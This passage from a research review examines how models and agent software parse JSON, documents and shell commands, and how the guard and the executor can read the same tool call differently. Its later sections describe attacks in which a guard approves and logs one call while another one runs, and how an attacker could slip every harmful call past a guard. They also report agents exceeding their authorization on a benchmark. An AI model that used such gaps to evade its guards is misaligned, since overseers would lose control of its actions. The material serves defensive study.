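The fast step doesn't yet cover chart text or print headers in spreadsheets, or the contents of PowerPoint slides. It also missed text too small for a person to read, and Li hasn't yet tested whether the vision model would leave such text out. A visible instruction would reach the model unchanged, because Prism is meant to preserve what a person sees.

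## Experiments on how models read and write structured data

In Li's tests, three current models answered every question correctly when given text from clean files, but each question was about a single claim or number. Agents often receive longer, more structured input, such as a hotel site's full list of rooms in JSON, and they have to write their own JSON to act on it.

Researchers have studied three abilities that are easy to confuse. Writing valid structure means producing data that fits a schema and that a parser accepts. Recovering structure means working out which key or record each value in the input belongs to. Judging equivalence means deciding whether two pieces of data mean the same thing. A model that is good at one may be poor at another. For example, Ana's agent could write a valid calendar entry but take the arrival date from someone else's booking.

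### Valid JSON with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked for the answer as JSON. It used 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 209 about documents that OCR had converted to text, and 115 about meeting transcripts.

Most models formatted their replies correctly. On the Wikipedia questions, 19 of the 21 models produced invalid JSON less than 2% of the time, including six that never did. The worst, GPT-OSS 20B, produced it 13.2% of the time. For the median model, 97.5% of replies also fit the schema.

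To check the content, the researchers compared the value at every path, such as the name of the second director in a list. If G is the set of paths in the correct answer, g(p) is the correct value at path p and r(p) is the model's value, then

value accuracy = |{p ∈ G : r(p) = g(p)}| / |G|

These are the results for the model with the most accurate values on each kind of text:

| Text | Model | Replies that fit the schema | Value accuracy |
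|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Converted documents | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

GPT-5.4 shows the gap between fitting the schema and being correct most clearly. On the Wikipedia questions, 99.97% of its replies fit the schema, but only 48.6% were correct in every field.

Valid JSON can hold wrong values because a schema specifies names and types, not whether the values are correct. In one meeting transcript, the speakers discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded the range as "25 to 35". Both ranges are strings, so both fit the schema. Neither the validator nor the next program to use the data has the transcript, so neither can check the range against it.

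The scoring is strict, so these figures overstate how often a person would call a value wrong. A model that wrote "United States" instead of "American" got no credit, nor did one that listed the right values in a different order. Replies that broke the schema scored zero on values too, which explains nearly half of GPT-OSS 20B's lost marks. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could. They estimate that about 3% of the reference answers to the Wikipedia questions contain errors. They work for the company that made one of the tested models, which came sixth overall.

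*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) found the same gap in a smaller experiment. Models were asked to describe a code-analysis task as JSON, which ordinary code then turned into a query. Two large open models produced usable JSON in all 60 of their trials, with up to three attempts per trial, but the queries returned the right result in only 58.3% and 55.0% of trials. Two small models produced usable JSON in only 65.0% and 53.3% of trials.

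### What constrained decoding guarantees

Developers can enforce the form with constrained decoding, the technique behind modes that make a model's output match a schema. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, describe how it works. A program first converts the permitted format into a machine with a fixed number of states, each of which determines what may come next. (Formats with unlimited nesting also need a stack.) The program then repeats three steps for every token:

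1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The program removes every token that would break the format.
3. It picks one of the remaining tokens and moves the machine to its next state.

If p_i is the model's probability for token i, and m_i is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

q_i = m_i p_i / (m_1 p_1 + … + m_K p_K)

where K is again the size of the vocabulary.

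Suppose the model is writing Ana's booking and has just written the key `nights`. The schema requires an integer, so the program rules out letters and quotation marks but allows both 2 and 3. The model's own probabilities still determine which one it writes. If the email didn't mention the length of the stay, the model might have given null the highest probability, but the schema doesn't allow it, so the model has to write a number.

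Singh and colleagues turned on schema enforcement for three models and repeated the questions about meetings. Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The share of replies that fit the schema rose to 95.6% and 86.9% for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The researchers don't explain why some replies still didn't fit. One possible reason is their limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, since enforcement guarantees a fit only for replies that the model finishes.

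Enforcing a format too early can also make the content worse. Nguyen and colleagues tested small open models on school mathematics. Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% when it had to write JSON from the first token, even though the JSON included a field for its reasoning. It scored 77.9% when it reasoned freely and the program enforced the format only for the final answer. The gap was much smaller for newer models, such as Qwen3 8B, which scored 89.2% when it wrote JSON from the start and 91.8% when it reasoned freely first.

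The researchers also tried enforcing the format as soon as the model wrote an opening curly bracket. Qwen3.5 9B then scored 61.9%, compared with 93.4% when the program waited for the model to finish. The program had treated brackets in the model's working as the start of the answer, which amounts to a parser differential within the decoding process.

The better version always produced valid JSON, but the JSON didn't always match the reasoning before it. In one case, the reasoning ended with $52,500 but the model wrote 52 in the answer field, perhaps because the format didn't allow a comma inside a number. In another, the reasoning ended with 0 but the model wrote 30. Nguyen and colleagues give these as examples and didn't count how often such mismatches happened.

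A grammar can't prevent every structural error. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), a study of values that models put under the wrong record, used a grammar that fixes the field names and nests packages inside shipments and shipments inside orders. This ensures that each package is in a shipment, but not that it is in the right one. The grammar also allows two shipments in one order to have the same number, which would be a repeated key.

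### Reading JSON directly or by writing code

When a tool returns a long JSON response, an agent can read it directly or write a short program to get the answer. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, IBM Research, October 2025) found that writing code has an advantage of 3% to 50%.

The researchers collected real responses from six web services, including ones for hotel bookings, car rentals and company filings. The average response length for each service ranged from about 24,000 to 74,000 characters. They used 50 templates to make 1,298 questions of three types. To answer them, the model had to look up one value (such as the number of rooms of a certain kind), filter the records (for example, to list the hotels with free parking), or combine several records into a total or a count.

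They tested 15 models, 13 of them open, along with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model either answered from the JSON or wrote Python code, which the researchers ran. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, without a schema or instructions to reason:

| Model | Look-up: direct / code | Filtering: direct / code | Combining: direct / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.8 / 65.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 | 59.6 / 72.2 |
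| GPT-4o | 91.4 / 72.6 | 44.4 / 63.7 | 46.0 / 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.2 / 84.8 | 41.6 / 60.9 | 53.4 / 79.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.9 / 78.3 | 0.0 / 60.4 | 58.3 / 88.6 |

Code helped most models with filtering and combining, but ten of the 15 were better at looking up a value without it. Claude Sonnet 4 was better overall without code. Kate and colleagues describe the 3% to 50% range as the benefit of code for questions that require reasoning over the data, but their comparison across all questions gives 2% to 47%. The top of that range comes from GPT-OSS 120B. Its score of zero on filtering probably reflects the format of its answers more than its reading, since extra words could make a correct answer count as wrong.

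When models read the JSON directly, they sometimes found the right key in the wrong record, for example giving the area of a different type of room. They also confused keys with similar names, such as `name` and `room_name`. As the JSON response grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. Models did better when the answer was near the end. Cutting the JSON down to the parts needed for the answer raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, although a real agent wouldn't know in advance which parts to keep.

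Having the model write code avoids some of these errors because an ordinary parser recovers the structure, and the model only has to specify which values to read. The result then also depends on the parser's rules. If Ana's theatre order reached the model with both `seats` keys, Python's standard parser would keep the second, and the program would report four. The same model might report two if it read the order itself.

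The study measured how well models find things in ordinary JSON. It didn't include repeated keys or other input that parsers read differently. All 15 models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents.

### From structure to sentences and back

*Scoring Both Directions* (Dan, September 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 on a formal representation of English, a graph that shows which predicates a sentence contains and how their arguments connect them. A hand-written grammar defines the graphs, and a program called ACE can use it to turn a sentence into a graph or a graph into a sentence. Dan gave the models three examples of each task and no special training.

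The models wrote good sentences from the graphs. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely the wording matches a reference sentence, Opus scored 76.3, Sonnet 65.7 and ACE 61.8. A system trained on 72,000 examples had scored 66.1. Dan also used ACE to turn the models' sentences back into graphs, which mostly matched the original graphs.

The models did much worse at producing graphs from sentences. The F1 score below combines the share of the correct graph that a system found with the share of its own graph that was correct:

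| System | Graphs in a valid format | F1 | Exactly correct graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 97.1% | 91.0 | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 65.5 | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.4% | 57.2 | 0.6% |

As with JSON, few of the errors were in the format. The models usually found the right words but not the grammar's exact names for them. For example, they split "send back" into two parts, where the grammar has one predicate. They also attached arguments in the wrong places. ACE had an advantage because the reference graphs come from the grammar it uses, and it had learned to rank analyses partly from the same texts.

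Dan concludes that a good score for writing sentences doesn't show that a model has learned the formal representation. It would also be unsafe to infer from a poor score for producing the representation that a model can't understand it. The model had to read a graph to write each sentence, so the good results suggest that it can get the meaning out of structured input without being able to reproduce the structure by the grammar's rules. Neither score gives an error rate for JSON, because JSON marks its structure with brackets and colons, whereas the reader of an English sentence has to work out which words belong together.

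Conventional parsers also did better than language models in an older test of sentence syntax, reported in *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025). The parsers were right 83% to 96% of the time when they used grammar rules from their training data, and language models did much worse.

### Models that correct what they should extract

A model can understand a text and still extract data from it poorly, because it may return what the text should have contained. Nguyen and colleagues noticed this in the logs of an earlier experiment, in which one model answered in prose and another extracted the answer. One task was to join the last letters of several words. The first model often gave a wrong answer by putting hyphens or spaces between the letters. The second sometimes removed them, so those wrong answers were marked correct. Nguyen and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

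In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in models that read images. They took 1,455 pages of text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and asked 15 systems to copy out each page. In one version of the English pages, they scrambled the middle letters of some words. Conventional OCR programs and Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original words, but Qwen3.5 4B restored 27.35% of them and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for transcription, restored 58.63%. The altered words also caused errors in the rest of the page. One model's error rate on unaltered words rose to 7.3 times its usual level.

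These results complicate the idea of giving a model an image of the page so that it receives only what a person sees. If the guesthouse had misspelt Ana's surname, a model that silently corrected the spelling would keep her from learning that her booking didn't match her passport. However, the rates of such corrections vary so much between systems that a developer could avoid most of them by choosing a different system.

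Some models also replace the terms a data format requires with their own. *LLM StructCore* (2026) compared how a Claude model and ordinary code converted medical summaries into 134 fixed fields. The model wrote "yes" where the format required "certainly chronic". It also made different mistakes on different runs, while the code produced identical output every time.

Training partly explains why models miscopy data. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training reduces a model's average error per token, which doesn't guarantee that a long copy will be exact. When a copy goes wrong, the model often replaces the correct token with a plausible one, according to research reviewed in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026). The same review reports that leading models copy random strings almost perfectly. In a random string, there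 is usually no more plausible token to substitute, so models may copy a booking reference more reliably than a misspelt name. But repetition can cause errors. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another.

### Judging whether two structures match

Differential testing needs a way to decide whether two parsers' outputs mean the same thing. *Differential Testing of YAML Parsers*, a master's thesis at Paderborn University, tried using a language model for this. It tested 16 YAML parsers in ten programming languages on 1,000 automatically generated inputs and compared three ways of judging the results.

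The most successful method was a majority vote among parsers that rewrote each output in a standard form, much like the vote in Crossy. It found differences in meaning in 28.9% to 41.1% of the cases it could rewrite, depending on the group of parsers. The language model classified 13.3% of cases incorrectly. The thesis's abstract doesn't name the model or say whether it mostly missed real differences or reported false ones. If the vote was right, the model did better than a judge that always answered "the same", which would have been wrong in roughly 29% to 41% of cases. It still wasn't accurate enough to replace the vote.

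The third method measured how similar two texts are by comparing their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text. It gave similarity scores above 0.99 to outputs that contained different types of data. For example, a guesthouse's settings file might include the line `breakfast: no`, which parsers for an older version of YAML read as the logical value false and parsers for a newer one read as a word. The results look nearly alike as text, but a program that expected true or false might treat the word "no" as true.

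Other studies found lenient judges too. When Kate and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compare answers with the correct ones, it accepted many wrong answers. Rule-based scoring can also be too lenient. When Dan replaced every predicate name in the correct graphs with nonsense, the graphs still scored 79.2 out of 100 on one standard measure, about the same as Opus's real attempts.

What counts as the same depends on the purpose. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-BiEval*, break each piece of data into facts, each consisting of a path, a key and a value. If A and B are the two sets of facts, their similarity is

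|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two versions of Ana's order that agree on the play but not on the number of seats share one of three distinct facts, so they score 1/3. This measure adjusts for data types to ignore formatting differences, so it may treat the number 2 and the string "2" as equal, although the YAML thesis counts type differences as real. It also applies only after parsing. By then the parser would usually have chosen one value for a repeated key, so the score would not show that the key was repeated.

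### Repeated keys, deep nesting and nested quotation

No published experiment appears to directly test how current models resolve repeated keys, deeply nested data or nested quotation in their input. This is the main gap in the evidence on how models read structured data.

The closest evidence on repeated keys comes from prose. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) put two conflicting answers to a question into a long text. Models usually gave an answer without mentioning the conflict, and still missed most conflicts when the researchers dropped an instruction to reply with only a name. A model might pass over a second `seats` key in the same way, but two keys a line apart are easier to compare than two sentences in a text of up to 25,000 words. Kate and colleagues found better results for answers near the end, but this doesn't show that a model would keep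 the last value of a repeated key, because they moved a single correct record around and never gave the models two competing values. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) examines repeated keys in the calls that models write, not which value a model takes from its input.

Kate and colleagues found no clear link between how deeply an answer was nested in the JSON and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy. They used whatever depths the six services happened to provide, so they didn't test extreme cases. Zhao and colleagues found that deep nesting caused consistent difficulty for 15 open models, but those models were generating data from a description rather than reading it. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) includes examples with ten levels of nesting, but in small invented programming languages instead of JSON.

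Nested quotation matters most in email, where a reply may quote a forwarded message that quotes an earlier one, each with its own sender and date. Models can confuse these layers, as Choi and colleagues showed by placing false senders in the body of a message, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with ordinary replies. The nearest benchmark is about fiction. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) matches more than 35,000 quotations from 22 English novels to their speakers and describes the task as an open challenge.

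A direct test would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model many versions of Ana's order, swapping the two numbers, moving the keys further apart and placing them at different depths. The researcher would need to run each version several times, along with a matching order that has only one `seats` key, to separate the effect of the repeated key from ordinary mistakes. The test should record the number in the model's next tool call as well as its answer to a question, because a model that mentions the conflict when asked may still book two seats.

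## Measurements of agent software in ordinary use

A repeated key like the one in Ana's theatre order usually comes from a carelessly written program or a deliberate test. Optional fields are far more common, and two programs can read them differently even when both work as intended.

### An optional field with a default value

Suppose the Harbour Guesthouse gives agents a tool for ordering breakfast. Its schema requires a date but not the number of guests:

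```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "date": { "type": "string" },
    "guests": { "type": "integer", "default": 2 }
  },
  "required": ["date"]
}
```

Ana is travelling with a friend and asks her agent to order breakfast for both of them on 4 April. The model sends only `{"date": "2027-04-04"}`, which fits the schema but omits the number of guests. If the guesthouse's confirmation program adds the default of two guests, Ana receives a message about breakfast for two. If the kitchen's program treats the missing number as one guest, the kitchen makes one breakfast.

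In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz reported a test in which six commercial models each made 40 calls to a tool that had an optional field. Five omitted the field in every call. OpenAI's strict mode always produced complete calls. The test used a single tool, so it doesn't show how often models omit optional fields in general.

The researchers also surveyed 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers. These were the 100 most-used servers on Smithery, a public registry, and six official reference servers. The tools had 4,693 distinct schemas. The researchers checked each schema with two validators, programs that test whether data fits a schema, under two versions of the rules for writing schemas. They also compared a call that omitted the default values with the same call after a program had filled them in.

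The results differed for 558 schemas (11.9%), on 64 of the servers. For 17 of these schemas, the validators gave different results on whether the schema itself was valid. For the other 541, the arguments depended on whether a program had filled in the defaults, as in the breakfast order.

The 11.9% is a share of schemas, not of calls that went wrong. A call goes wrong only if the model omits the field, two programs handle the omission differently, and the difference affects what the tool does. If the kitchen's code also assumes two guests when the number is missing, Ana and her friend both get breakfast. Even then, a guard that receives an empty field may approve a call it would have flagged if the value had been filled in, as with Ana's shared calendar.

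Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared 11 deployed parsers and found that 43 of the 55 possible pairs disagreed on at least one of 22 inputs with repeated or altered keys. No pair disagreed on the ordinary JSON inputs included as controls.

Data types were a partial exception. Two official MCP libraries disagreed on 21 of the 22 unusual values that at least one of them accepted. Most of these were whole numbers too large for 64 bits, which a booking tool would rarely receive. A more ordinary case was a number written as a string, which one library converted and the other rejected. A model that wrote `"2"` instead of `2` for the number of guests would therefore succeed on one server and get an error from another.

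The researchers also built attacks in which a guard approved and logged one call while the executor ran a different one. Only one of the safeguards they compared stopped every attack. It parses each call once and passes on only the fields in the approved schema, and it blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls.

### Public registries and fixed versions

A survey of popular public servers provides little evidence about the private servers that companies build for their own agents, and it may not represent public servers well either. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers from a random sample. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% lacked the optional labels that show an agent, for example, whether a tool can delete data. In an earlier sample of hand-picked servers, the figure was 41.5%. Default values could also be more or less common on obscure servers than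 on popular ones.

No tool in the random sample had a fatal error in its schema. This fits the Smithery results, where most differences arose because programs applied valid schemas differently.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz read the schemas that the registry published but didn't run the servers' code, so they couldn't tell how many servers fill in their own defaults. Such defaults would make many of the 541 differences harmless. They also counted each distinct schema once, regardless of how often agents used it.

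Researchers ran the parser tests on fixed versions of each program, mostly with default settings. Fixed versions let other researchers repeat a test, but the results can soon go out of date. For instance, the way the MCP Go SDK reads keys changed twice in early 2026. Some companies also keep old versions running for years or change the settings. The tests show what particular versions do with particular inputs, but not how many working agents combine two versions that read the same input differently.

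### Commands that change on the way to a shell

Records of real work come closer to showing how often calls go wrong. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines commands that coding agents sent to a shell, a program that runs text commands. The agent's software takes the command out of the tool call, adds some text and passes the result to the shell. The shell parses it and starts another program, which parses its part of the command. Quotation marks and backslashes can have different meanings at each step.

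The researchers collected 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions in which six developers at one company used Claude Code and Codex on Windows. Because rerunning old commands could have deleted or overwritten files, the researchers sent each command along its original path but replaced the program at the end with one that only reported what it received.

They then used the receiving program's parser to decide whether the command's meaning had changed. Different texts can represent the same command, and in one check, comparing the texts directly wrongly flagged 15 of 35 commands whose meaning had not changed.

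The study, which covered two shells, Bash and PowerShell, found that 12% of the "exposed" calls Claude Code sent to Bash change. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cite the 12% as the share for exposed shell calls in general. A Bash call counted as exposed if it contained a pair of backslashes, a block of text called a heredoc, or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call counted as exposed if it had an argument that was empty or contained a space, a backslash or a double quotation mark.

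| Calls in the company's records | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed Bash calls from Claude Code | 902 of 7,491 | 12.0% |
| Exposed PowerShell calls | 297 of 4,491 | 6.6% |
| All exposed calls | 1,199 of 11,982 | 10.0% |
| All shell calls | 1,199 of 47,828 | 2.5% |

These are minimum figures, because the researchers replayed the calls with the shortest text that the agent's software adds, and longer additions caused further changes. The rates may not apply elsewhere, because the problem depends heavily on how a particular agent starts a particular shell. Only 7 of two outside developers' 657 exposed calls on Windows changed, and none of the same developers' 161,214 Codex calls on Linux did.

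Most of the changed Bash calls had lost one backslash from a pair. Of the 663 such calls that ran, 535 carried out the wrong action without reporting an error. If Ana's agent had been saving a note that contained two backslashes in a row, the file might have ended up with one, and no error would have prompted the agent to check it.

Yang and colleagues examined 426 calls that failed with a parsing error in Bash or Python. In 306 of them, the model had written a valid command and the software had altered it, but each error message presented the problem as a fault in the model's text. The agent recovered from only 162 of these 306 failures by trying again. The model had made the mistake in only 84 of the 426 calls, and the remaining 36 failed in another program that the command had started.

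The records can mislead evaluators too, because they show the command the model wrote and the error that followed, but not the text the shell received. When a language model reviewed the records of 102 failures, it blamed the agent's model for 97 of them. In their reference labels, which they based mainly on two people's judgments, the researchers attributed 56 to the software.

Yang and colleagues fixed the Bash problem by saving each command in a file and telling the shell to read the file, which bypassed the step that had altered the command. None of the 3,540 calls run this way changed, and the method typically added four milliseconds. In a separate test with PowerShell, showing models both versions of a changed command helped no more than showing them the usual error.

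In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of one extra parser. They gave models 56 command-writing tasks, 42 of which involved awkward text such as mixed quotation marks. They ran each reply twice, once directly and once through the extra parser. The extra parser lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight model configurations.

Warning the models about the extra parser before they wrote their commands helped six of the eight. GPT-5.6-sol lost 64.3 points when its original commands went through the parser, but regained 60.7 when it knew about the parser in advance. Comparing only its direct-path score with its score after the warning would show a gap of 3.6 points and miss how much the model had to compensate. The researchers chose the tasks to expose such failures, so these figures don't estimate how common they are. Correct escaping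 by the software removed the loss.

### Tool calls that never reach a tool

Software can also lose a tool call before any guard or executor receives it. A model produces text, and the program that runs the model has to find the tool calls in it. One such program is vLLM, which is open-source and widely used. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer using it to run Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All 1,286 tool calls in a standard test had passed validation on Moonshot's own service, but only 218 of more than 1,200 expected calls succeeded on vLLM.

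Most of the failures came from the model's input. vLLM had left out a marker that prompts the model to begin its reply, and sometimes inserted a scrap of code where an earlier message had been empty. Calls also failed because of the format of their IDs. The parser was written for IDs such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser stopped with an error and discarded the whole call, even if the rest was valid.

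The model tended to write the shorter form of an ID when earlier messages contained it. Moonshot's service avoided this by rewriting old IDs before passing them to the model. After several fixes, roughly 1,000 calls succeeded on vLLM. More than 300 still failed validation, some because the model requested tools that weren't available rather than because of a software error.

*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that, with some settings, vLLM loses a model's tool call and returns a normal reply with an empty list of tool calls, just as it would if the model had chosen not to use a tool. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found a similar problem with Ollama, a program for running models locally, which rejected requests for two models before the models received them. Because the test software didn't record the rejections properly,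 an evaluator could have scored both models 0% on tasks they had never attempted.

The share of errors caused by software rather than the model varies widely. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) sorts failed tests of the company's own software for running models by likely cause. It attributes 21 of Kimi K2.6's 22 failures to the software, including three timeouts, and a newer version removed all 21. For GPT-OSS 120B, it attributes two of 14 failures to the software. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no failures in 46 tests.

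### Scores that depend on the parser

Evaluation programs usually parse a model's reply before scoring it, so the parser's rules can change the test result. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, a more tolerant parser reduced the share of unreadable replies from 13.2% to 0.5% for a small, specially trained model.

The 13.2% was especially misleading because the model had just completed an extra stage of training. Before that stage, the strict parser had failed on only 2.8% of the model's replies, so the training seemed to have damaged the model, but it had only switched labels. A developer who relied on the strict parser might have discarded a working model.

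As with the frontier models, the choice of parser made no difference for eight of the study's 11 trained versions of the small model. The researcher introduced the tolerant parser after looking at the replies, which can tempt people to choose a rule that favours their model. To guard against this, the researcher applied both parsers to every model and reported both results.

The scoring of replies that neither parser could read also affected the results. The study tested whether models would decline to forecast events that nobody could predict. In one experiment, 51 of Qwen3.7-plus's 68 replies were unreadable, and the scoring counted each of them as a decision not to forecast. With that scoring, the model appeared never to forecast such events, which would have been the right behaviour.

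A small mismatch can reduce a score to zero. In *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), a small model scored 0% at identifying types of security threat in 50 examples when a strict parser read its replies, and 76% when a tolerant parser read the same replies. The strict parser discarded every answer because it didn't recognize the label the model used. Both parsers recognized the label for the severity of the threat, and the model scored 58% on severity with either one.

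Tolerant parsing can also cause errors. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, examined the scoring programs of eight benchmarks that ask multiple-choice questions about images. When a reply doesn't clearly name an option, some of these programs choose the option with the most similar spelling. One such program, for a benchmark about defects in industrial parts, treated the reply "The object is a nail" as a "Yes" and marked it correct.

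On that benchmark, replacing the spelling rule with one that marks every unclear reply wrong lowered two models' scores by 21 and 22 points. It made no difference for three models that always answered with a clear letter. People who didn't know the right answers then read 110 of the unclear replies. They found that the models had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but the spelling rule had marked 72% correct. The stricter rule marked 17% of the replies wrong even though the model had given the right answer in words.

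The same benchmark also has a close parallel to repeated keys. Its developers released 13 versions of the scoring program for different models. If a reply contains several option letters, 11 versions keep the last and two keep the first. The difference had no effect on the models the programs were written for, but it changed the score by 9.5 points for a model that reasons in writing, even though all its replies contained a readable letter. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks report how many replies lack a clear answer and give scores under at least two rules.

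## What differing readings mean for the oversight of agents

When a scoring program misparses a reply, someone can correct the score later. The same kind of disagreement matters more in a guard, because the guard's decision lets an action go ahead.

### What an approval covers

A guard approves or blocks a tool call based on its own reading of the call, but the executor acts on a separate reading. The guard's approval therefore applies to the resulting action only if the two readings agree on everything the decision depends on.

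Let b be the characters of a tool call, g(b) the guard's reading of them and e(b) the executor's. The guard's policy P turns any reading into a decision: allow, refuse or ask the user. The guard acts on P(g(b)), but the right decision about what will happen is P(e(b)). The two decisions are certain to match if

g(b) = e(b)

They can also match if the readings differ only in something the policy ignores, such as key order. In Ana's case they didn't match, because the guard treated the missing calendar field as blank while the executor filled in the shared calendar. The guard applied the right rule to the wrong values, so a better policy would not have helped.

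Two position papers from May 2026 discuss this problem more broadly. In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues define the gap as the difference between what a person intends to authorize and what an agent ends up doing. They trace it to incomplete instructions, outside content that redirects the agent, and constraints that get lost as work passes between agents.

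In one example, Alice asks for an economy flight the next morning for under $250. One agent keeps to morning flights, and another picks an economy ticket at $235. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and fees without checking her budget, so she pays $263. Each step looks acceptable by itself, but the total is over her limit.

Parser differentials aren't among the three sources, although no single program misbehaved with Ana's calendar entry or with Alice's flight. Alice's booking service lacked her budget, so passing on more information could have saved her $13. It would not have kept Ana's trip private, because her guard and executor both already had the whole call.

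*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A correct compiler preserves the program's meaning through every intermediate step. An agent should likewise preserve a user's intent as it turns a request into a plan, tool calls and finally operations on a computer. The paper sets four requirements: every action traces back to the user's instructions, data goes only where it is permitted, untrusted text doesn't distort the model's judgment, and tools do only what they are declared to do. None of the 11 defences rated in the paper fully meets all four.

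One account divides an agent's work into reasoning, building a tool call and running it. This leaves out the handover, when several programs parse the finished call again, but the compiler comparison fits that step well. If one of those programs changes the call's meaning, the result no longer follows from the request, even if the model and the tool both work properly.

Neither paper reports experiments. Wu and colleagues conclude that developers need checks while the agent is working, because a check at the start can't account for what the agent will encounter. But these checks also have to read the proposed action, so they have the same weakness as Ana's guard.

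### Guards, people, reviewing models and logs

The evidence is strongest for automated guards. Doyensec demonstrated cases in which a guard approved one call and the executor ran another, as did Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz. No one has reported harm from such a disagreement in a working agent.

A person who approves a call also judges one reading of it, and the content of that reading depends on the product. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 15 products with approval prompts and found that most request approval for single commands or calls, but some tie the approval to the tool rather than to the literal command. Many coding agents write the summary that the person reads.

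Even reviewing the literal command may not be enough. Yang and colleagues found that software sometimes altered commands after Claude Code had written them. A person who approved one of those commands from the model's text would have approved a command that never ran. This is an inference, because the study didn't examine approvals.

A model that reviews an agent's work may receive the agent's description, the extracted text of a document or a record of past calls, any of which can differ from what happened. In the same study, a reviewing model that had only the records usually blamed the agent's model, even when the software was at fault.

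Reviewers that use the same extractor also share blind spots. If a second model checks the total in the guesthouse's quote from the same text as the first, it will probably confirm £1,000,000. Nobody seems to have tested this with a pair of models, but the PDF gaps that misled a weaker Claude model also misled stronger ones. A reviewer that reads the file by a different method would be more useful than a more capable reviewer with the same text.

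*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a log written after an action supports an audit but can't prevent an irreversible effect. The log may also record the guard's reading instead of the executor's, as it did in the attacks by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz. A reviewer then can't detect the difference, however carefully they check the log, unless they also have a record from the executor.

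### Are other failures more important?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that differing readings deserve little attention, because agents often do the wrong thing even when every program reads their calls identically. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of assigned tasks. No combination of model and agent software avoided the problem, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce it. By comparison, no pair of parsers tested by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz disagreed on ordinary JSON.

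Planted instructions don't need a disagreement either, and text can sway a model without giving it any instruction. Qu and colleagues express the ideal as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here J is the agent's judgment, q the user's request, d the untrusted text the agent has to read, and δ an addition that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, if a guesthouse's page calls it "the finest in Cornwall", that shouldn't change how an agent ranks its rooms against a rival's. No current defence guarantees this, and a guard that blocks forbidden tool calls can't stop a biased ranking, because the ranking involves no such call.

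Correctly read actions can also combine to produce a result the user has ruled out. Ana might allow her agent to put the trip in her own calendar and, a week later, to share that calendar with a colleague. The colleague then learns about the trip. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving each action separately can't catch this, and that a full log shows it only to someone willing to piece the events together.

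The sceptic is right about frequency for JSON. The sceptic's case is weaker for documents and shell commands, since Li found mismatches in 7% of spreadsheets and Yang and colleagues found changes in 2.5% of shell calls. Neither percentage is directly comparable with 19.2%, which is a share of benchmark tasks.

How often the readings differ in ordinary use is also little guide to how often they will differ in an attack. Suppose a guard catches 90% of the harmful calls that it reads the same way as the executor, and none of the others. If the two readings agree on 99% of harmful calls, the guard catches 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, of them. The loss is small as long as the disagreements are accidental. But an attacker who can choose the input could make every harmful call one that the two read differently, and the guard would then catch none.

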